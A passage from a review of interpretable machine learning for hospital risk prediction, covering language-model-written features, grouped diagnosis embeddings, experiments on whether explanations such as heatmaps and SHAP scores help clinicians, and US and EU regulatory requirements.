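With default settings, the readable model looks better than the black box by 0.025. After tuning, it is worse by 0.026, because logistic regression has almost nothing to tune. A study that tunes the black box less carefully can easily make it seem that interpretability doesn't reduce performance.

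### Features written by a language model

Better features can improve a simple model. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter began the current approach in 2023 with CAAFE, which gives a language model a description of a dataset and asks it to write code for new features. CAAFE keeps the features that improve predictions on a validation set, a group of patients held back from training. Each feature has a name and a formula that anyone can inspect.

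Karami and colleagues extended the idea to hospital measurements taken at irregular times. In their system, FeatEHR-LLM, the language model sees no patient records. It writes five short programs per variable, with a clinical reason for each, and may not use plain averages or extremes. It then writes 20 clinical questions that need several variables, such as how severe the patient's metabolic dysfunction is, and five programs to answer each one. The procedure runs five times.

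The system keeps any program that runs and returns a number. It doesn't check whether the feature improves predictions; the boosted trees that use the feature determine that. Karami and colleagues compared the features with four plain statistics per variable (mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum) and with tsfresh, a library that computes a large standard set of time-series features. The last two columns of the table also include the plain statistics.

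| Task | Plain statistics | With tsfresh | With FeatEHR-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, 2012 challenge data | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Sepsis, 2019 challenge data | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Death in hospital, Boston | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| Death in hospital, many hospitals | 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.838 |
| Respiratory failure, 12 hours | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.785 |
| Shock, 12 hours | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
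| Respiratory failure, 48 hours | 0.780 | 0.846 | 0.841 |
| Shock, 48 hours | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.868 |

The average gain is 0.030 over the plain statistics but only 0.009 over tsfresh, which uses no medical knowledge. On the first task, the gap between the two is 0.003, far smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.02 in each score. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having more features, and a smaller part from the language model's clinical ideas.

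Karami and colleagues also asked the language model to assign risks directly from the patients' measurements. On 1,000 patients from each of three datasets, it reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.88, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for boosted trees using its features. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, so a newer one might do better at both tasks.

One of its features is called "urine output variability". The code calculates

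variability = Σ |next reading − this reading| / (number of readings − 1)

and the attached explanation is that large swings may indicate unstable kidneys. Suppose one patient's hourly urine output falls from 90 to 60 to 30 mL, and another's rises from 30 to 60 to 90. Both get a value of 30, although the first patient's kidneys may be failing and the second's recovering. The formula also ignores the time between readings. A patient with a single reading gets the default value, which the instructions suggest setting to 0, the same as a patient whose output is perfectly steady.

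A doctor who reads the code can spot these problems in a minute, but could not spot them by looking at a coordinate of a hidden state. Karami and colleagues warn that a language model can invent plausible but wrong definitions, and that understandable code may still be clinically invalid. They recommend expert review before use.

### A loop that tests each feature

*MedFeat* describes a more selective system, which works in a loop:

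1. Train a model on the original variables and rank them by their SHAP values on the validation patients.
2. Draw two groups of three variables, favouring the important ones.
3. For each group, ask the language model to write new features as code. The request includes the rankings, the features that succeeded or failed earlier, and a description of what the prediction model can't learn by itself.
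4. Add each group's features in turn, retrain the model, and measure its score on the validation patients.
5. Keep the better group's features unless the score has fallen by more than 0.01.

The loop runs three times. The rule in step 5 allows a feature to stay even if it makes predictions slightly worse, and the lower score then becomes the standard for the next round. This tolerance is there because validation scores are noisy. In a check on three tasks, a tolerance of 0.01 gave a larger average gain than no tolerance, but no tolerance worked best for the rarest outcome.

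Step 3 produces different features for different models. For predicting discharge within a day, the language model gave logistic regression the product of age and time in hospital, because a regression does not multiply variables on its own. It gave XGBoost a feature combining the variability of breathing rate and blood oxygen, a pattern over time that trees cannot easily derive from separate columns.

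After tuning, the new features raised the average AUROC of logistic regression from 0.722 to 0.730 and that of XGBoost from 0.748 to 0.753. Logistic regression with the new features still scored below XGBoost without them, closing only about a third of the gap. The choice of language model made little difference in tests without tuning, where the average AUROC stayed between 0.715 and 0.724 with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a much smaller open model.

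Small gains can still matter when an outcome is rare. On hospital wards in Oxfordshire, about one patient in 300 died within a day. In a test on 18,447 patients, XGBoost with default settings predicted 36 of 59 deaths and raised 5,226 false alarms. With the new features, it predicted 39 deaths and raised 4,318 false alarms. Both versions raised more than 100 false alarms for each death they predicted, which is too many for use on a ward.

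Readable features are also easier to move between hospitals than a network. When the researchers applied features written for the Boston data to the Oxfordshire patients, XGBoost improved in all five runs, by 0.004 to 0.047. But features generated without medical knowledge can make predictions much worse. OpenFE, which tries many arithmetic combinations of the variables, lowered the AUROC of logistic regression for deaths on the ward from 0.839 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

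### Fixed rules and grouped diagnoses

Feature engineering can also follow fixed rules. In *Evaluation of the impact of expert knowledge*, Björneld, Hammar and colleagues (2025) tested a Swedish system called aKDFE on predicting ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous heart rhythm that some drugs can cause. The system first applies rules from earlier medical projects to each event in the record, such as counting the days between two events. It then gives each patient a single row, with the number of times each feature occurs and the sum of its values.

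The first step brought no significant improvement, and neither did adding risk scores from an expert database of drug side effects. The second step raised the best AUROC from about 0.92 to 0.998, which is hard to believe for an outcome up to a year away. The input most correlated with the outcome was a diagnosis code for irregular heartbeat. Björneld and colleagues say leakage is possible, but note that patients with earlier heart trouble are at higher risk. The AUROC is poor evidence for the method because it can't distinguish between these explanations.

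Another approach keeps the learned representation of diagnoses but translates it into familiar groups. Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, start from ICD2Vec, which represents each diagnosis code by 1,024 learned numbers. They choose one typical code, or anchor, for each clinical group and measure how similar each of the patient's codes is to every anchor. For code i and group j, with similarity sᵢⱼ, they compute

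rescaled similarity = (sᵢⱼ − lowest similarity for code i) / (highest for code i − lowest for code i)

The patient's feature for a group is the highest rescaled similarity among all their codes. In this invented example, the patient has two diagnoses and there are three groups:

| | Kidney group | Heart group | Infection group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, similarity | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
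| Kidney failure, rescaled | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Heart failure, similarity | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Heart failure, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Patient's feature | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The patient has a value of 0.75 for infection but no diagnosis of infection. A doctor who read this as "probably infected" would be wrong. Vatiwutipong and colleagues caution that the values don't measure the probability of belonging to a group or the severity of a disease.

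The features predicted well. For critical outcomes of emergency visits, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.893 with either the features or the original ICD2Vec numbers, compared with 0.855 with yes-or-no groups. A neural network did better with the original numbers (0.901) than with the features (0.871). In a second dataset with only 811 different codes, the plain codes did as well as the features or the ICD2Vec numbers. The emergency data included diagnoses from the same visit, so leakage has probably raised the AUROCs for those data.

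### When named features are still unreadable

Vatiwutipong and colleagues rated their own features for readability, and no clinicians tested them. One of the features also has a misleading name. In one version, the anchors are single codes chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and one is Z66, the code for a do-not-resuscitate order. Its feature can be high for a patient without such an order, because the patient's other diagnoses resemble those of dying patients. Vatiwutipong and colleagues see this as a way to discover groups of critically ill patients, but on a ward, a high value next to the words "do not resuscitate" could be dangerous.

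A feature can also have an exact definition that is hard to read. One aKDFE feature is named "2105=ALL-1060-2007=DF_JM_1-1070-1033". According to the documentation, this means roughly the number of days from a patient's last diagnosis to the date on which the system counted their oral drugs. Björneld and colleagues point out that users can decode every feature in this way, but the definition doesn't explain to a doctor why the feature should predict an arrhythmia.

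A model with too many features is hard to read, even when each feature is clear. With 95 variables, FeatEHR-LLM requests up to (95 × 5 + 20 × 5) × 5 = 2,875 programs, many of which differ only in a threshold. Karami and colleagues argue that boosted trees benefit from these near-copies. Keeping just the most informative of every five lowered the AUROC by only 0.007 on average, but could still leave 575 features. *MedFeat* kept between 3 and 15 new features per task on average, few enough that a logistic regression using them can be read in full.

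Additive models have the same limit. A doctor could look through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an hour, but 3,000 curves would take 50 hours at a minute each, and the doctor would have to repeat the review after every retraining. For a single patient, software can sort the terms by size so that the doctor could check the ten largest. But a protective effect as wrong as the one for asthma might be eleventh on the list, so the doctor would have to look at all the curves to be sure of finding it.

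## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions, and are they necessary?

Doctors on a ward rarely have time to read a model's curves. They usually get a risk score, sometimes with a short list of reasons. To find out whether the reasons improve decisions, researchers have to give clinicians cases and check what they decide. Clinicians consistently ask for reasons, but experiments so far have found little or no benefit from them.

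### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. They wanted to know which variables had led to the alarm, so they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decision to patients and colleagues.

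The clinicians also wanted to know the model's limits, such as a part of the patient's history that it lacked. They could accept an imperfect model if it was clear why it fell short. They asked for a measure of certainty and for the recent change in the patient's condition that set off the alarm. Reasons that don't affect what a doctor does next were of little use. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, doesn't help if the next step is the same at any age.

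Hardly any of this concerns a network's internal workings. Developers can list the inputs, known gaps and recent trends without describing any learned features. Identifying which variables drove a particular alarm is harder because it requires an attribution method that is faithful to the model.

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about an alert that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians saw explanations of the same correct alert from two attribution methods that disagreed. Most were not troubled by the disagreement. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alarm seriously even if "the explanation's not that great".

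Ten of the 14 people interviewed asked for trends in vital signs and similar data that they could act on, not routine facts such as length of stay. Explanations seemed most useful to junior staff and to people new to the tool. But every alert in the interviews was correct, so nobody had to use an explanation to catch a mistake.

Clinicians generally prefer short explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked SHAP bar charts best. They wanted counterfactual explanations, which show what changes to the record would change the prediction, only on request. But an explanation can also be too simple for clinicians. Physicians in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* unanimously rejected a display of simple rules that approximated the model, and one of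 them called it "false security."

### Heatmaps and a biased model

The best-known experiment on decisions is a randomised study that Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure, such as pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A model rated how likely each cause was, and half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

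The team deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. In such cases the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. AHRQ's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, reports that the clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73%. The table shows how that accuracy changed, and its last figure comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

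| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model led clinicians to make about 11 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 without the heatmap and 9 fewer with it. The heatmap reduced the loss only slightly, even though it showed clinicians where the model had gone wrong. Jabbour argues that a heatmap helps only if the clinician understands both the heatmap and what it implies about the model.

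The study used images, so it is only indirect evidence about health records. A bright patch over the ribs is harder to interpret than "age 81" at the top of a list of reasons, so clinicians might more easily spot bias in a model that uses records. But highlights added little for experts even when the model was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and highlights, but the gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant.

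Another approach is to hide predictions that are probably wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians treating respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions made their decisions worse, and withholding those predictions undid part of the harm. The false positive rate returned to what it was without a model, but false negatives rose among clinicians who had not used AI before. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers also knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas software on a ward would have to estimate this from the model's uncertainty.

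### Decisions about sepsis and deterioration

Several newer experiments use predictions from health records, mostly for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and often disagree about the doses.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors choose doses for 16 patients each. The doctors saw no advice for some patients, and for others saw the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's suggestion, or the suggestion with a list of the inputs that mattered most to it. The suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL per hour without the list and 85 mL per hour with it. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with or without the list.

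The reasons did not increase the model's influence. The doctors rated the usefulness of the reasons at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the advice more closely. Nobody knows the right dose for such patients, so the experiment can show how much the advice changed the doctors' decisions but not whether it improved them.

In a follow-up, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors worked in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen showing AI advice. The researchers had written the advice, and some of it was clearly dangerous, such as raising the vasopressor dose sharply in a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior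 opinion, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe ones.

The doctors do not seem to have relied on the explanations to do this. Festor and colleagues had eye-tracking data from 19 of them, who looked more at the recommendation when it was unsafe, but no more at the four explanations on the screen. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), reports that the doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not match how much they looked at them. However, every recommendation came with explanations, so the experiment can't show what the doctors would have done without them. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and subtler errors would be harder to catch.

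The largest of these experiments, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), started from a model with learned features. Its network turns each patient's record into a learned representation. The model then finds the past patients with the closest representations and uses their outcomes to estimate the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. On 6,928 patients kept out of training, the model's choices looked better overall than the original doctors', but not in several kinds of complex case.

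The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician decided one case without advice and the others with one of three kinds of advice.

| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
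| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. No kind of advice was significantly better than none, although the single recommendation came close.

The physicians did well with a poor model because they adapted its recommendations. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, which was far more likely to be the best choice than a less similar one. They still followed the model too readily at times. They chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

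This experiment compared forms of advice and did not test the effect of adding reasons, but it shows that physicians can improve on a wrong recommendation by thinking again about the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think again, and five of them were in the group that saw a single recommendation. Longer lists of recommendations seem to have taken attention away from the patient. One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

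Evidence on alerts for general deterioration is still mostly opinion. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians the output of a recurrent network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians saw three kinds of explanation for each of five patients: attribution scores from integrated gradients, a counterfactual, and a rule such as "if lactate is above 1.4 and heart rate is above 92".

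The clinicians tended to agree that each kind of explanation had increased their trust in the predictions, most strongly for attribution scores, which averaged 0.54 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also slightly changed their own rankings of the five most important signs after seeing an explanation. But the study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and because all five patients really did look high-risk, it can't show whether trust would have risen just as much for a false alarm.

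*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a model's advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores, but accepting advice more often helps patients only if the advice is good. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported some kind of explanation, but few showed how the explanation would change what clinicians do.

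In daily use, the problem may be that alerts rarely lead to action. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a sepsis alert in clinical use in which 30% of nurses, and 9% of doctors and other prescribers, reported that an alert had changed how they managed a patient. Better explanations would not help much if the alert came too late or repeated what staff already knew.

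### Why good reasons can make a wrong prediction convincing

Attribution scores depend only on the model and the patient's inputs, so everyone with the same five values as the invented patient gets the same predicted risk, 13.6%, and the same reasons, such as high creatinine and an antibiotic order. If the model is well calibrated, about 14 in 100 such patients will die and the rest will live. A doctor can't use the reasons to tell which group this patient is in, because they are the same for both.

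Reasons can still reveal a mistake if they are absurd or if the doctor has information the model lacks. But false alarms rarely come with absurd reasons, because most patients who set off an alarm have some abnormal results, and the explanation lists them.

Plausible reasons can make doctors trust a prediction too much if they underestimate how often wrong predictions have them too. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 predictions are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones come with plausible reasons. Then 63 right and 24 wrong predictions have plausible reasons, so a plausible reason should raise a doctor's confidence only from 70% to 72% (63/87). A doctor who assumes that only 20% of wrong predictions have plausible reasons would raise it to 91% (63/69), which is 19 points too high.

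According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experiments have shown that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The paper also describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians were better at resisting it.

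People also tend to judge an explanation by whether it agrees with them. Wysocki and colleagues (2022) found that explanations had negative effects linked to confirmation bias in a significant group of health professionals. Twelve of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said agreement with their own thinking built trust. Clinicians' good ratings of TI-SAE's feature labels also measure plausibility, and would not protect against confirmation bias.

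Doctors could also wrongly reject a network because its explanation seems implausible. Some doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment thought that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. A faithful explanation may look wrong to doctors if the network has found a real pattern that they don't know about.

### Are explanations necessary?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required an understanding of how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and lithium for bipolar disorder is still only partly understood. Theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so London gives priority to careful tests of whether a treatment works. He thinks a hospital should accept an opaque model if tests show that it is accurate and reliable for a specific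 use, and should not use it for anything else.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They noted that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not which features in those parts mattered, so people assume the model used whatever seems sensible to them. Explanation methods only approximate the model, so a doctor can't rely on them to justify a decision about one patient. They thought explanations could help find faults in a model before hospitals adopt it, but argued that the main safeguard should be thorough validation in many populations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also argues for verification, based partly on Jabbour's results.

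London's comparison with drugs supports an opaque model that has passed a trial and whose performance someone continues to check, but few models meet that description. Regulators approve most drugs after randomised trials with patients, whereas researchers have tested most clinical prediction models only on old records. CONCERN, the early-warning system that uses nurses' behaviour, is an exception because it has had a trial. Tests on old records can mislead, and Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made outcomes worse when a hospital used it. Models also need continued checking because their performance can change when a hospital replaces its software, while a drug's composition stays the same. The AUROC of one of Nestor and colleagues' models fell by as much as 0.29 after such a change.

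Another argument for explanations is that doctors are responsible for individual patients. Validation can show that a model is right about most people, but a doctor needs a reason to ignore it in a particular case. One senior emergency clinician interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues said that if a model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous".

The invented patient shows how an explanation could supply such grounds. Suppose the laboratory mislabelled a tube, and Wednesday's creatinine of 1.9 belongs to someone else. The regression's table shows that creatinine accounts for much of the 13.6% risk. A doctor who doubts the result can repeat the test, enter the new value of 1.1, and get a risk of 4.5%. With the score alone, the doctor might not think to repeat the test.

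For this purpose, the explanation only has to identify the main inputs correctly, not reveal what the network's learned features mean. Rudin would go further and use a readable model, which always shows the inputs' real contributions. But no experiment described here found that doctors use reasons this way. In the simulation, they rejected dangerous doses without looking more at the explanations. In Jabbour's study, most of the harm remained even when the heatmap clearly highlighted the fault.

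The case for requiring explanations of single predictions is therefore weak at present. There is a stronger case for telling clinicians a model's inputs and limits, because this information is easy to provide, clinicians ask for it, and it lets them see what they know that the model doesn't. For the invented patient, telling the doctor that the model doesn't use nurses' notes would be enough, because the doctor could then take the drowsiness into account.

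### What regulators ask for

The main American and European rules ask for information about predictive tools, but none of them requires anyone to explain a network's learned features.

The US health department certifies hospital record software. From January 2025, its rules required makers of certified software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the patients in its training data, whether the inputs include details such as race or sex, and how well it performed in outside tests. All of this describes the model as a whole. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals cannot count on continuing to receive this information.

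The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software, partly on the condition that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked developers for a plain-language account of the inputs, the general logic, the data behind the tool and the results of testing. It also treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, which would rule out most sepsis and deterioration alarms even if clinicians could interpret them. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but guidance can't remove conditions set by law.

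The European Union's AI Act of 2024 counts AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and must state each system's accuracy and known risks. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under the Act, these duties start to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year. A separate right to an explanation of individual decisions covers certain listed uses, including emergency triage, but not medical devices in general.

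A network with learned features can meet the requirements about the model as a whole. Curiosity's developers, for example, could publish its 14,704 tokens, its training population and its test results, though a doctor would learn much less from such a list than from the names of five variables. The European requirement that users can interpret the output also seems achievable, since it concerns what a risk of 13.6% means, not how each hidden unit contributed to it.

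A network's recommendation is much harder for a doctor to review independently than a regression's. A doctor can check the five products in the regression's table with a calculator. For a network, the doctor gets attribution scores that may not reflect how it reached the recommendation, and it is doubtful that reading them counts as reviewing the basis of the recommendation. If doctors cannot independently review that basis, American hospitals can still use the network, but it is regulated as a medical device, and the FDA judges it mainly on evidence that it is safe and works.
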